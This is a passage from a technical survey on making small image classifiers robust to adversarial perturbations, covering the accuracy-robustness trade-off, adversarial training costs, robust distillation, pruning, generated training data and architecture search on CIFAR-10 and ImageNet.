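Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that the conflict is not built into image data. They measured the L∞ distance from each training image to the nearest training image of another class. On CIFAR-10, the smallest such distance was 0.212, nearly seven times the usual budget of 0.031. The smallest distance between a test image and a training image of another class was 0.220. On SVHN, which contains photographed house numbers, the smallest distance between training images of different classes was 0.094, or three times the budget, after they removed three duplicate or very noisy examples.

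They call a dataset r-separated if images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, and they prove that such data allow perfect accuracy under any perturbation up to r. The proof constructs a classifier that picks the class nearest to the input, treating each class as the set of all its possible images. A clean image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from the others. Moving it by r or less leaves it within r of its own class and at least r from the others, so the answer does not change. If 0.212 were the true separation for CIFAR-10, this classifier would withstand perturbations of up to 0.106, more than three times the usual limit.

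The artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues is not r-separated, because its two classes follow normal distributions, whose infinite tails overlap. Their theorem also requires a perturbation budget of at least twice the weak features' mean. Yang and colleagues conclude that the theorem does not apply to image benchmarks, where the budget is small compared with the distance between classes.

Their argument rules out one explanation, that CIFAR-10 images of different classes lie so close together that no classifier could be both accurate and robust on them. But separation in the L∞ norm is easy to achieve. Two images are at least 0.212 apart if just one of their 3,072 values differs by 54 brightness steps, which is true of almost any two photographs. Such separation is weak evidence of how easily a network can learn to tell cats from dogs.

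Limited data are one obstacle, because the classifier in the proof depends on having every possible image of each class. With only the training images, the closest substitute is to pick the class of the nearest one, but a new photograph of a cat may well be nearer to a training image of a dog than to any training image of a cat. The measured distances show that test images are far from the wrong classes, but not that they are closer to the right one.

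*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that a robust classifier can exist even when no algorithm can reliably learn it from the available training data. The theorem uses a family of artificial tasks, each of which has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy. The sign of one feature always gives the label, so an algorithm can easily learn a linear classifier with 100% clean accuracy. The robust classifier has to use a more complicated rule based on other features. No learning algorithm averages even 51% robust accuracy across the family from the training data it gets.

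Capacity is another obstacle. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022) proves that networks of reasonable size can robustly classify a finite training set, but that low robust error on new inputs can require a network whose size grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, even when the classes are well separated and a linear function can separate them. This is a worst-case result. If the images vary in only a few independent ways, a network size exponential in that smaller number is enough.

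Yang and colleagues found that the main weakness of the training methods was overfitting. With TRADES at a weight of 6 on CIFAR-10, their network reached about 91% accuracy on training images perturbed by ten-step PGD, but 48.6% on test images perturbed the same way. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off some of the network's units during training, raised robust accuracy to 52.3% and clean accuracy from 84.5% to 84.7%. This supports their view that at least part of the conflict comes from the training methods. Some conflict remained, because the same network reached 93.8% clean accuracy with ordinary training. With standard adversarial training, dropout raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points but lowered robust accuracy by 0.4 points.

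Yang and colleagues also suggested architecture search as a way to narrow the gap.

### Why a small network has a harder choice

Dropout helps a network that fits its training data too closely, but Mądry and colleagues' narrow ResNet could not fit its perturbed training images. Such a network may have to give up some clean accuracy to gain robustness, even when a larger network might not.

In *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, Nakkiran (2019) proved that simple classifiers must trade clean accuracy against robustness on several artificial tasks. Every simple classifier for these tasks is vulnerable to adversarial attack. Robust classifiers exist, but they have to be more complex, and exponentially so for some of the tasks.

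The earlier example of crosses and circles is similar. The straight line classifies every clean point correctly but fails under attack, while always answering "cross" is right half the time with or without an attack. This trade-off arises only when the classifier cannot bend its boundary.

Yang and colleagues' MNIST results show the same effect in trained networks. They trained a smaller and a larger convolutional network with TRADES at three trade-off weights, and attacked them with ten-step PGD at a perturbation budget of 0.1.

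| Weight 1/λ | Smaller, clean | Larger, clean | Smaller, PGD-10 | Larger, PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.3% | 99.6% | 96.6% | 98.1% |
| 3 | 99.0% | 99.6% | 96.7% | 98.5% |
| 6 | 97.5% | 99.6% | 93.7% | 98.7% |

The larger network became more robust as the penalty weight rose and lost no clean accuracy. The smaller one gained almost nothing between 1 and 3, and at 6 it was worse on both measures. Its accuracy on clean training images had also fallen, from 99.8% to 97.5%, so the problem was not overfitting. Its output became smoother, which is the penalty's purpose, but it became worse at telling the digits apart. A weight that suits a large network can therefore be too high for a small one, and comparing networks at a single shared weight can exaggerate the effect of size.

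Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in bigger networks on CIFAR-10. When they raised the weight from 1 to 6 on a wide ResNet with about 46 million parameters, its accuracy under PGD-20 rose 7.5 points and its clean accuracy fell 3.7 points, a gain of 2.0 points for each point lost. ResNet-18 gained only 1.1 points for each point lost when the weight rose from 1 to 5. The two networks differ in depth as well as width, and neither is mobile-sized.

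In *Once-for-All Adversarial Training*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-34 whose narrower versions could also run alone. The quarter-width version has roughly 1.3 million parameters, which is closer to phone size. Its clean accuracy was still reasonable, but they judged its robust accuracy "too degraded to be meaningful" and dropped that width from their experiments. They blamed a lack of capacity, though sharing weights between the widths may also have contributed.

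Mądry and colleagues' narrow ResNet had a natural error of 20.6% and a boundary error of 35.7% under PGD-20, compared with 12.7% and 41.5% for the wide one. The attack overturned fewer of the narrow network's correct answers, partly because there were fewer to overturn. The narrow network's lower robust accuracy therefore came entirely from its additional mistakes on clean images.

In more recent large models, extra size reduces boundary error as well. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists robust ImageNet networks tested with AutoAttack at 4/255 on the same 1,000 images. Among the XCiT transformers, going from 26 to 104 million parameters raised clean accuracy from 74.5% to 75.8% and robust accuracy from 43.1% to 49.6%. Boundary error fell by 5.2 points and natural error by only 1.3. Between two ConvNeXt networks, with 29 and 50 million parameters,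 clean accuracy rose from 73.4% to 75.0% and robust accuracy from 50.1% to 53.6%. With 1,000 images, the sampling error on each accuracy is more than one point, so the clean differences are uncertain. All these networks have more than 20 million parameters, so the pattern may not extend to mobile-sized ones.

The ConvNeXt network with 50 million parameters was also four points more robust than the XCiT with 104 million, at nearly the same clean accuracy. In Awad and colleagues' comparison, DenseNet-121 beat ResNet-50, which is three times its size, by 2.9 points on clean images and 1.8 points under PGD-20 at 2/255. DenseNet-121 has 8.1 million parameters and passes each layer's output to all later layers in its block.

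## Making a small network robust by training alone

Architectures of similar size can differ by several points in clean and robust accuracy, which is the reason to search for a good one. Better training can also add several points without changing the architecture. A searched network is therefore an improvement only if it beats a standard mobile network trained equally well.

### The cost of PGD training and how to cut it

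Computing the attack takes up most of the time in PGD training. In *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019) timed the training of a MobileNetV2 with 2.3 million parameters on CIFAR-10. On one RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, 200 epochs took 41.1 hours with ten PGD steps and 5.1 hours without an attack. The longer time is manageable for a single mobile-sized network, but a search that trained 100 candidates this way would occupy the card for more than five months.

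Free training, which Awad and colleagues used in their ImageNet comparison, avoids the separate attack computations. It trains on the same batch m times in a row, and each pass moves the perturbation one step further. Dividing the number of epochs by m brings the total computation back to that of ordinary training. However, the weights change after every step, so the perturbation is never a full attack on the current network.

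This drawback was serious for MobileNetV2. In Goldblum and colleagues' tests, the network reached 80.5% clean accuracy and 46.9% accuracy under a PGD-20 attack at 8/255 after PGD training. Free training gave 82.6% and 23.1% with m = 4, and 72.3% and 28.0% with m = 8. The MobileNets in Awad and colleagues' comparison might therefore have been more robust with full PGD training.

YOPO, short for "You Only Propagate Once", makes most of the attack steps cheaper. By the chain rule, the gradient for the pixels is the product of two parts:

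∇ₓL = J₁ᵀ · p

Here p is the gradient of the loss with respect to the first layer's output, and J₁ describes how that output changes with the pixels. Computing p takes a pass through the whole network, while J₁ involves only the first layer. YOPO computes p once, reuses it for several pixel updates, and then recomputes it. For example, five full passes with three updates each change the pixels 15 times. The updates are approximate because the true p changes as the pixels change.

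Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, list a large YOPO network, a WideResNet-34-10, with 87.2% clean accuracy and 44.8% under AutoAttack at 8/255. That is about level with the network that Mądry and colleagues released, which has a similar architecture. A TRADES network with the same architecture as the YOPO one has 84.9% and 53.1%, so the choice of loss can matter more than the exactness of the attack steps. (The newest entries in the RobustBench table used here are from 2024.)

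Single-step training reduces the attack to one step per update. Partway through training, the network can suddenly lose nearly all its robustness to PGD while still resisting the single-step attack. It has then learned to make that one step miss the adversarial examples, which still exist nearby. The networks that Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM images ended in this state, with 0.0% accuracy under PGD-20. Anyone who uses single-step training therefore has to keep checking the network with a stronger attack.

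The collapse is avoidable. RobustBench includes two PreActResNet-18s (a variant of ResNet-18) from papers on fast adversarial training, with 43.2% and 43.9% accuracy under AutoAttack. Two ResNet-18s trained on the same data with other methods reached 51.1% and 52.5%.

*EasyRobust* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared publicly released ResNet-50s with its own on ImageNet, under AutoAttack at 4/255. Full adversarial training gave 65.1% clean and 34.9% robust accuracy, free training gave 60.0% and 28.6%, and single-step training gave 55.6% and 26.2%. The training recipes also differed in other ways, so the speed of the training attack may not explain the whole gap.

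Mao and colleagues also trained EfficientNet-B0, which has 5.3 million parameters, with full adversarial training. It reached 61.8% clean and 35.1% robust accuracy. This made it as robust as ResNet-50 with about a fifth of the parameters, but 3.3 points less accurate on clean images. It is a demanding baseline for an ImageNet network found by architecture search, since it was trained without a teacher or extra data.

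### Learning from a robust teacher

Knowledge distillation trains a small network, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger one, the teacher. These probabilities are called soft labels. For a picture of a cat, the teacher might output 60% cat, 30% dog and 10% everything else, whereas the ordinary hard label is 100% cat.

Goldblum and colleagues first trained the student on clean images only. A MobileNetV2 student had 0.0% robust accuracy when its teacher was a ResNet-18 without adversarial training, which also had 0.0%. With an adversarially trained ResNet-18 as the teacher, which had 44.5% robust accuracy under PGD-20, the student reached 38.2%. It picked up most of its teacher's robustness in 5 hours of training instead of 41.

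However, better teachers produced less robust students. An adversarially trained WideResNet with 84.4% clean and 45.8% robust accuracy produced a student with 92.5% and 5.5%. This is probably because such a large network fits its training images almost perfectly, so its soft labels on them are close to the hard labels, and a student that matches them gets little more than ordinary training. This would also explain why the student's clean accuracy was eight points higher than its teacher's.

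Mixing in true labels did similar damage. With the ResNet-18 teacher, giving them a weight of only 5% in the loss reduced the student's robust accuracy from 38.2% to 9.7% and raised its clean accuracy from 76.9% to 91.6%.

Adversarially robust distillation (ARD) adds an attack on the student. One training step goes as follows.

1. Run the teacher on the clean image x and record its soft label T(x).
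2. Take ten PGD steps within the budget of 8/255 to find the perturbation δ that most raises the student's cross-entropy loss on the true label y.
3. Run the student on x + δ and measure how far its output is from T(x).
4. Adjust the student's weights by one gradient step to reduce this distance. The teacher stays fixed.

The full objective is

minimise over θ the average of [ α · t² · KL(Sᵗ(x + δ), Tᵗ(x)) + (1 − α) · L(Sᵗ(x), y) ]

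KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The temperature t divides both networks' raw scores before they become probabilities. A high temperature evens out the probabilities, so the student also learns how the teacher ranks the wrong classes. It also shrinks the gradient, which the factor t² offsets. The weight α sets how much the student follows the teacher rather than the true label. On CIFAR-10, Goldblum and colleagues used t = 30 and usually α = 1, in which case the true label affected only the attack.

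The teacher never processes perturbed images, so ARD took the same 41 hours as PGD training. The table gives the results for MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The WideResNet teacher, trained with TRADES, has 46.2 million parameters and reached 84.9% clean and 56.6% robust accuracy.

| Training of MobileNetV2 | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 80.5% | 46.9% |
| TRADES | 83.6% | 44.8% |
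| ARD, non-robust ResNet-18 as teacher | 84.2% | 44.6% |
| ARD, robust MobileNetV2 as teacher | 81.2% | 48.0% |
| ARD, robust ResNet-18 as teacher | 79.5% | 50.2% |
| ARD, robust WideResNet as teacher | 82.6% | 50.4% |
| Same, with α = 0.95 | 84.7% | 46.3% |

With the WideResNet teacher, ARD beat PGD training on both clean and robust accuracy at α = 1, and beat TRADES on both at α = 0.95. Better results at two different balances between clean and robust accuracy are stronger evidence than a single comparison would be. ARD also did better under a 1,000-step PGD attack, with 50.0% robust accuracy compared with 46.5% for PGD training. On CIFAR-100, ARD raised MobileNetV2's robust accuracy from 22.8% to 27.6% and left its clean accuracy almost unchanged at 55.5%. These results were not tested with AutoAttack, a stricter evaluation that did not exist yet.

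The student of the robust ResNet-18 was almost six points more robust than its teacher, so copying the teacher can't fully explain its robustness. ResNet-18 improved by nearly seven points, to 51.2%, when it served as its own teacher. Soft labels therefore seem to help by themselves, perhaps because they are easier targets. On perturbed training images, Mądry and colleagues' narrow ResNet typically gave the correct class a probability of about 33%, so a target of 60% would have been much closer than 100%.

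The ResNet-18 teacher, at 44.5%, was also unusually weak. Zhang and colleagues' ResNet-18, trained with TRADES and no teacher, reached 50.6% under PGD-20, so outperforming this teacher is less impressive than it sounds.

Goldblum and colleagues also combined ARD with free training. With m = 4, the student reached 83.5% clean and 37.1% robust accuracy in 5 hours. Its robust accuracy was 14 points higher than with free training alone. The student they distilled from a ResNet-18 teacher on clean images had slightly higher robust accuracy, 38.2%, although they describe the student trained with both methods as more robust than any they had distilled on clean images. The ResNet-18 teacher's student had only 76.9% clean accuracy, so ARD with free training gave the better balance for about the same computing time.

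### Soft labels throughout, and tests with AutoAttack

*Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation* (2021) removes the true labels altogether. Its method, RSLAD (robust soft label adversarial distillation), uses the teacher's soft label for the clean image in both parts of the min-max problem:

- the attack chooses δ to maximise KL(S(x + δ), T(x));
- the student minimises (1 − α) · KL(S(x), T(x)) + α · KL(S(x + δ), T(x)).

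The student thus has the same target for the clean and the perturbed image. ARD used the hard label both to generate the attack and as the target for the clean image, if the clean image had a target.

The soft labels have to come from a robust network. *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation* reports no gain in robustness from training on the outputs of a non-robust teacher, or from label smoothing, which spreads a little probability evenly over the wrong classes. This agrees with the table above, where ARD with a non-robust teacher was 2.3 points less robust than plain PGD training.

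Goldblum and colleagues had tested both of RSLAD's changes within ARD, using ARD's settings, without success. Adding a second divergence term for clean images raised clean accuracy slightly but sharply reduced robust accuracy. Using an attack that maximised the divergence lowered clean accuracy and didn't improve robustness. These results suggest that RSLAD's success depends on the details of its setup, though they don't show that the changes fail in RSLAD itself.

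Mousavi and colleagues more recently tested distillation on a phone network, MobileNetV3. With a WideResNet-34-10 as teacher, RSLAD brought it to 81.2% clean accuracy and 50.5% accuracy under PGD-20 on CIFAR-10, gains of 1.2 and 1.9 points over TRADES. For ResNet-50, RSLAD raised clean accuracy from 84.7% to 86.0% but left robust accuracy at 52.6%. Distillation therefore reduced the gap in robust accuracy between the two networks from 4.0 points to 2.1.

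This and the ARD results set a baseline for searched networks of two to four million parameters. On CIFAR-10, standard MobileNets trained with a robust teacher reach about 81% to 83% clean accuracy and about 50% accuracy under PGD-20 at 8/255. If a searched network beats only a MobileNet trained without a robust teacher, its lead may come from its training rather than its architecture.

Recent work tests students with AutoAttack and tries to explain why some strong teachers fail. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) classifies a WideResNet-28-10 as a bad teacher despite its 87.5% clean accuracy and 63.4% accuracy under AutoAttack. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) deliberately uses such teachers, including some of the best networks on RobustBench, to train ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2. This is a useful stress test,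 but it favours a new method because older methods are known to do badly with these teachers.

The gains among the latest methods are small. On CIFAR-100, *CARD* (2026) uses a WideResNet-34-10 teacher with 29.2% accuracy under AutoAttack. A ResNet-18 student reached 27.8% with AdaAD, an existing distillation method, and 29.0% with the best version of CARD. A CARD version also had the highest AutoAttack accuracy among the MobileNetV2 students, but on CIFAR-10 the effect varied with the student and with the distillation loss that CARD was added to. *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples* (2026) claims the highest AutoAttack accuracy among the methods it compares, for two student architectures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. No method is clearly best yet, because the papers use different teachers and compare against different methods.

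### Pruning a large robust network

Pruning starts with a large network and removes the parts that matter least. Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero, which saves time only on hardware or software that can skip the zeros. Structured pruning removes whole filters, leaving an ordinary network with narrower layers that runs faster on any device, but it reduces accuracy more.

In *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019) found a problem with pruning a network before adversarially training it. In VGG-16 networks of three sizes, adversarial training left fewer weights at or near zero than ordinary training did. Weights that look dispensable after ordinary training may therefore be needed for robustness, and a robust network has fewer weights to spare.

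They combined the two processes using ADMM, an optimisation method that keeps a pruned copy z of the weights θ alongside the full network and repeats three steps.

1. Train θ on PGD images, with an extra penalty (ρ/2) · ‖θ − z + u‖² that pulls the weights towards the pruned copy.
2. Form a new pruned copy from θ + u by keeping the largest filters in each layer, up to the target number, and setting the others to zero.
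3. Add the remaining difference θ − z to the running total u, which strengthens the pull on weights that have not yet moved.

The network can use its full size early in training and is pruned gradually. On MNIST, this overcame the failure Mądry and colleagues saw in their smallest network. Ye and colleagues used the same architecture, with about 13,000 weights, and a perturbation budget of 0.3. Trained from scratch on PGD images, it classified 11.35% of test images correctly with or without an attack, exactly the share of 1s in the test set. When they pruned a network eight times as wide to the same size, it reached 97.3% clean and 92.2% robust accuracy.

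So the small network had enough capacity for a robust solution, but training from scratch failed to find it. Ye and colleagues tried seven ways of setting the initial weights with several optimisers, and ran each combination ten times. Only two combinations worked, each in one run out of ten, and the resulting networks were much less accurate than the pruned one. Some of the apparent lack of capacity in small networks may therefore be an optimisation problem.

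The differences on CIFAR-10 were smaller. The next table compares narrow versions of ResNet-18 trained from scratch with versions of the same width that Ye and colleagues pruned from the full network. The perturbation budget is 8/255, and the parameter counts are calculated from the widths.

| Width | Parameters | Scratch, clean | Pruned, clean | Scratch, PGD | Pruned, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
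| 1/16 | 0.04 million | 57.2% | 64.2% | 34.4% | 38.0% |
| 1/8 | 0.2 million | 71.2% | 71.8% | 42.5% | 42.9% |
| 1/4 | 0.7 million | 77.4% | 78.9% | 45.0% | 47.2% |
| 1/2 | 2.8 million | 77.3% | 81.8% | 47.3% | 48.0% |

The full network had 82.7% clean and 49.3% robust accuracy. Pruning three quarters of its parameters lowered clean accuracy by only 0.9 points and robust accuracy by 1.3. The pruned network's 4.5-point advantage in clean accuracy over a half-width network trained from scratch is less certain, because the half-width network was no more accurate on clean images than the quarter-width one, so its training run may have gone badly. Ye and colleagues also chose which version of each network to report by its loss on the test images, which makes all the figures somewhat optimistic.

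Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Compact and Robust Deep Neural Networks*, used a simpler procedure. They took an adversarially trained network and pruned it in 40 rounds, each time removing the smallest-magnitude weights or filters and then training for five more epochs. The kind of training between rounds mattered most. Their VGG16 began at 81.6% clean accuracy and 43.3% accuracy under ten-step PGD at 8/255. After they removed 90% of the individual weights, these figures were 78.4% and 39.8% with adversarial training between rounds, compared with 86.1% and 22.9% with ordinary training. When they pruned whole filters instead, also at 90%, ordinary training left no robustness.

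A WideResNet-28-5 kept even more of its accuracy. Removing 90% of its roughly 9.1 million weights leaves about 0.9 million, well within the mobile-sized range. Clean accuracy fell from 85.1% to 84.5% and robust accuracy from 42.6% to 39.7%. Structured pruning at the same ratio reduced them to 64.4% and 34.3%, so the higher accuracy depends on a device that can exploit scattered zeros.

Sehwag and colleagues also trained narrow VGG16 networks from scratch. At 90% structured pruning, the pruned network had 69.0% clean and 41.6% robust accuracy, and the one trained from scratch had 59.2% and 37.8%. At 50%, the pruned network led by only 2.2 points in clean accuracy and 0.4 in robust accuracy. With ordinary training, the pruned network's lead in clean accuracy at 90% was 4.2 points instead of 9.8, which supports Ye and colleagues' finding that starting with a large network is especially useful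 for adversarial training. However, the 40 rounds add 200 epochs to the pruned network's training, which may explain some of its lead.

Both methods use magnitude to choose what to remove, but a small weight may still matter under attack. HYDRA (Sehwag et al., 2020) gives each weight an importance score, adjusts the scores by gradient descent to lower the loss on adversarial images, and keeps the weights with the highest scores. Croce and colleagues list a HYDRA network, a large WideResNet-28-10, with 89.0% clean accuracy and 57.1% under AutoAttack. Their table doesn't include the number of remaining weights, so the entry can't be used as a result for small networks.

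### Extra training images

Robust networks often overfit their training images, and training on more images would help. Collecting and labelling images is expensive, so several groups have used generated ones. They train a generative model on the original images, use it to produce new ones, label these with a classifier, and add them to the adversarial training data.

The table shows how well training alone works for small networks. It lists every RobustBench entry for CIFAR-10 that is the size of ResNet-18 (about 11 million parameters) or smaller, evaluated with AutoAttack at 8/255.

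| Architecture | Year | Extra images | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 2021 | generated | 87.4% | 58.5% |
| PreActResNet-18 | 2021 | real | 89.0% | 57.7% |
| PreActResNet-18 | 2021 | generated | 86.9% | 57.1% |
| PreActResNet-18 | 2021 | generated | 83.5% | 56.7% |
| ResNet-18 | 2022 | generated | 84.6% | 55.5% |
| ResNet-18 | 2022 | none | 85.7% | 52.5% |
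| ResNet-18 | 2022 | none | 80.2% | 51.1% |
| PreActResNet-18 | 2020 | none | 79.8% | 43.9% |
| PreActResNet-18 | 2020 | none | 83.3% | 43.2% |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 2020 | none | 84.4% | 41.4% |

The best small network trained with generated images is 6.0 points more robust than the best one trained without extra images. The training recipes also differ, so the images may not explain the whole gain. The network trained with generated images reaches 58.5% robust accuracy, compared with 57.1% for a 2020 WideResNet-70-16 that was trained without extra images and has more than 20 times as many parameters.

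Network size still affects robustness when the extra images are available. The paper behind the top entry also reports results for a WideResNet-28-10, with about 36 million parameters, trained on generated images. It reached 63.4% under AutoAttack, 4.9 points more than the PreActResNet-18, with almost the same clean accuracy (87.5%). Those figures are the same as those of the WideResNet-28-10 that *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* classes as a bad teacher. If it is the same network, a small student will not necessarily benefit from generated images by learning from a teacher trained on them.

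It is not known how much generated images help a network of two million parameters. A network that cannot fit the perturbed versions of its original training images has less to gain from additional images than one that overfits them. RobustBench results cannot be used to answer this, because the only mobile-sized CIFAR-10 entry, the WideResNet-28-4 in the last row, has about 5.8 million parameters and uses a training method from 2020.

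## Which design choices affect robustness at equal size

Architecture search relies on differences in robustness between networks of equal size. When networks are trained the same way, these differences are about two points in the best-matched comparisons and six or more in looser ones. Networks are hard to match in size because parameter count and FLOPs both seem to affect robustness. Much of the design advice also comes from studies of networks with 20 million parameters or more.

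### How much small networks differ

In *Towards Accurate and Robust Architectures via Neural Architecture Search*, Ou, Feng and Sun (2024) compared nine searched networks, including their own ARNAS, on CIFAR-10. The networks have 2.0 to 5.6 million parameters, and all were trained with seven-step PGD. DARTS and PDARTS were found by searching for clean accuracy alone, and the others by searching for robust networks. The attack is AutoAttack at 8/255, and a multiply-add appears to count as one operation in the FLOPs figures.

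| Network | Parameters | FLOPs | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARNAS | 4.5 million | 1,270 million | 85.9% | 52.7% |
| NADAR | 4.4 million | 700 million | 86.2% | 50.4% |
| AdvRush | 4.2 million | 669 million | 85.6% | 49.3% |
| RACL | 3.6 million | 569 million | 84.0% | 48.6% |
| RobNet-free | 5.6 million | 800 million | 85.0% | 48.6% |
| PDARTS | 3.4 million | 551 million | 85.4% | 48.5% |
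| DARTS | 3.3 million | 547 million | 85.2% | 46.8% |
| DSRNA | 2.0 million | 336 million | 80.9% | 44.9% |
| ABanditNAS-10 | 5.2 million | 794 million | 90.6% | 16.0% |

Among networks with 3.3 to 4.5 million parameters, robust accuracy ranges from 46.8% to 52.7%. Some of this difference may come from size and compute rather than architecture, because apart from RobNet-free and ABanditNAS-10, the other seven networks rank in the same order by parameters, FLOPs and robust accuracy. ARNAS, the most robust, has more than twice the FLOPs of DARTS. Ou and colleagues infer that both FLOPs and parameter count affect robustness.

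Two differences in robustness are harder to explain by size. PDARTS is 1.7 points more robust than DARTS with almost identical parameters and FLOPs. RobNet-free is 1.9 points less robust than NADAR, although it has more parameters and FLOPs.

Measured robustness can depend strongly on the attack. ABanditNAS-10 had 81.3% accuracy under FGSM and 50.5% under PGD-20, close to DARTS, but only 16.0% under AutoAttack.

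Among the other eight networks, clean and robust accuracy mostly rise together, with a rank correlation of 0.76. Including ABanditNAS-10 would lower the correlation to 0.23. So a better architecture can improve both accuracies when the training is fixed, even though changing the weight in TRADES raises one and lowers the other. However, eight published designs are a small and selective sample.

Ou and colleagues also tested a ResNet-18 with 11.2 million parameters and just 38 million FLOPs, which reached only 43.2% accuracy under AutoAttack. On a full 32 × 32 image, a single 3 × 3 convolution between layers of 64 channels takes 3 × 3 × 64 × 64 × 1,024 = 37.7 million multiply-adds, and ResNet-18 has several of these. This version must therefore have shrunk the image before its main layers, probably because it kept the stem (the first few layers) of a network for 224-pixel photographs. Parameter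 counts alone don't reflect this disadvantage.

### Connection density and the placement of convolutions

*When NAS Meets Robustness* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2019) used a supernet to find out which patterns of connections improve robustness, because this required comparing far more architectures than anyone could train separately. The supernet is built from repeated copies of one cell, a small graph with two input nodes and four intermediate nodes. Each intermediate node adds up what it receives from earlier nodes. There are 14 possible edges between nodes, and each can carry a 3 × 3 separable convolution, an unchanged copy of the features, both or neither. This gives 4¹⁴, or about 270 million, possible cells.

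Their experiment on CIFAR-10 had three steps.

1. For every training batch, choose a random subnet, attack it with seven-step PGD, and update its shared weights on the perturbed images.
2. After training, draw 1,000 subnets at random and fine-tune each for three epochs with adversarial training.
3. Attack each subnet with PGD on validation images and rank the subnets by robust accuracy.

The subnets averaged 50.3%, with a long tail of much weaker ones. Guo and colleagues then trained a linear classifier to separate the best 300 from the worst 300, using a list of the operations in each cell. It classified 98.7% of these 600 cells correctly, though it had been trained on the same cells. Nearly all its weights were positive, so adding almost any operation made a cell more likely to be in the robust group. Robust accuracy also rose strongly with density, the share of possible connections that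 a cell uses.

A denser cell usually contains more convolutions and therefore more parameters. Guo and colleagues found that robust accuracy rose steadily with the number of convolutions, so a link between dense wiring and robustness does not show that the wiring itself helps at equal size.

Their next experiment partly separated the two effects. They grouped cells by budget into small (up to about 7 convolutions), medium (about 8 to 10) and large (about 11 to 14), and sampled 100 from each group. In the small and medium groups, cells were more robust when a larger share of their convolutions lay on direct edges, which join one node to the next, than on edges that skip over nodes. They therefore recommend filling the direct edges with convolutions first when the budget is small.

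The large group showed no clear pattern. Guo and colleagues suspect that dense connections matter more in this group. Its cells also have less choice in how many convolutions go on direct edges, since only four of the 14 edges are direct. A cell with four convolutions can place anywhere from none to all of them on direct edges, but a cell with 14 must use every edge.

These findings come from networks close to mobile size. Guo and colleagues used the findings to build RobNet-small, which has 4.4 million parameters and reached 48.3% accuracy under the PGD-20 attack. The larger RobNet-large has 6.9 million parameters, almost the same as DenseNet-121. Its accuracy under PGD-20 was 1.5 points higher than DenseNet-121's (49.4% against 47.9%), but its clean accuracy was 4.1 points lower, so the better connections did not improve both measures.

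Guo and colleagues also let every cell in the network have its own design. This made the search space too large to sample well, so they looked for a quick way to identify subnets likely to be less robust. For each cell, they computed a matrix of products between its input and output channels, averaged over image positions, and measured how much an attack changed the matrix. Across 50 subnets, larger changes in the deeper cells correlated with a larger gap between clean and robust accuracy. They rejected subnets with large changes before fine-tuning the rest, and this search produced RobNet-free.

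RobNet's advantage may depend on the training method. In Guo and colleagues' test, RobNet-large-v2, an enlarged version with 33 million parameters, beat the similarly sized WideResNet-28-10 by 3.4 points under PGD-20. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, trained both networks with TRADES instead, and RobNet-large-v2 scored 3.1 points lower than WideResNet-28-10 under PGD-20 and 4.2 points lower under AutoAttack. Nobody has published the same comparison for the small RobNets in these studies.

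### Narrowing or shortening the last stage

A wide ResNet processes an image in three stages. Each stage after the first halves the image's height and width and normally doubles the number of channels. In WideResNet-34-10, each stage has five blocks, and the stages have 160, 320 and 640 channels. Because it has the most channels, the last stage holds about three quarters of the network's 46 million parameters.

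In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested whether a network needs many blocks in its last stage to be robust. They gave each of three stages 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks and adversarially trained all 125 combinations on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD. Among networks with around 20 million parameters, robust accuracy under PGD-20 at 8/255 varied by about six percentage points, and some of these networks were more robust than others with over 80 million.

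The five best networks all had only one or three blocks in the last stage. The top-ranked network had nine, seven and one blocks in its three stages and about half as many parameters as the standard network, which ranked 45th. Shortening either of the first two stages made the network less robust.

Narrowing the last stage worked at least as well. When Huang, Wang and colleagues reduced it from 640 to 256 channels, the network shrank to 17 million parameters and its robust accuracy rose from about 52% to between 54% and 55%. However, removing the stage altogether lowered robust accuracy by two points.

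They then scaled all the widths of this narrowed network up and down together. The two smallest versions are mobile-sized.

| Parameters | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.07 million | 80.6% | 50.9% |
| 4.27 million | 84.3% | 54.1% |
| 17.05 million | 87.0% | 55.0% |
| 38.33 million | 87.7% | 55.3% |
| 68.12 million | 88.1% | 55.4% |

In Ou and colleagues' comparison, NADAR was 3.0 points more robust than DARTS under PGD-20. NADAR has a third more parameters, but size probably doesn't explain all of its lead. Quadrupling a network's parameters from 1.07 to 4.27 million added 3.2 points of robust accuracy, and another sixteenfold increase added only 1.3. Even at the first rate, a third more parameters would add less than one point.

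Standard MobileNets trained with a robust teacher reached about 81% to 83% clean and 50% robust accuracy, and the smallest network nearly matches them without a teacher. It needs more computation than they do because it uses ordinary convolutions. Judging by its layer widths, it needs about 300 million multiply-adds for a 32 × 32 image, as many as the standard MobileNetV2 needs for a 224 × 224 photograph.

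Its robust accuracy may also be somewhat inflated. The figure for the largest network in the table equals the one Huang, Wang and colleagues report elsewhere for the best checkpoint, selected by PGD-20 accuracy. At the end of training, that network's robust accuracy was only 51.1%.

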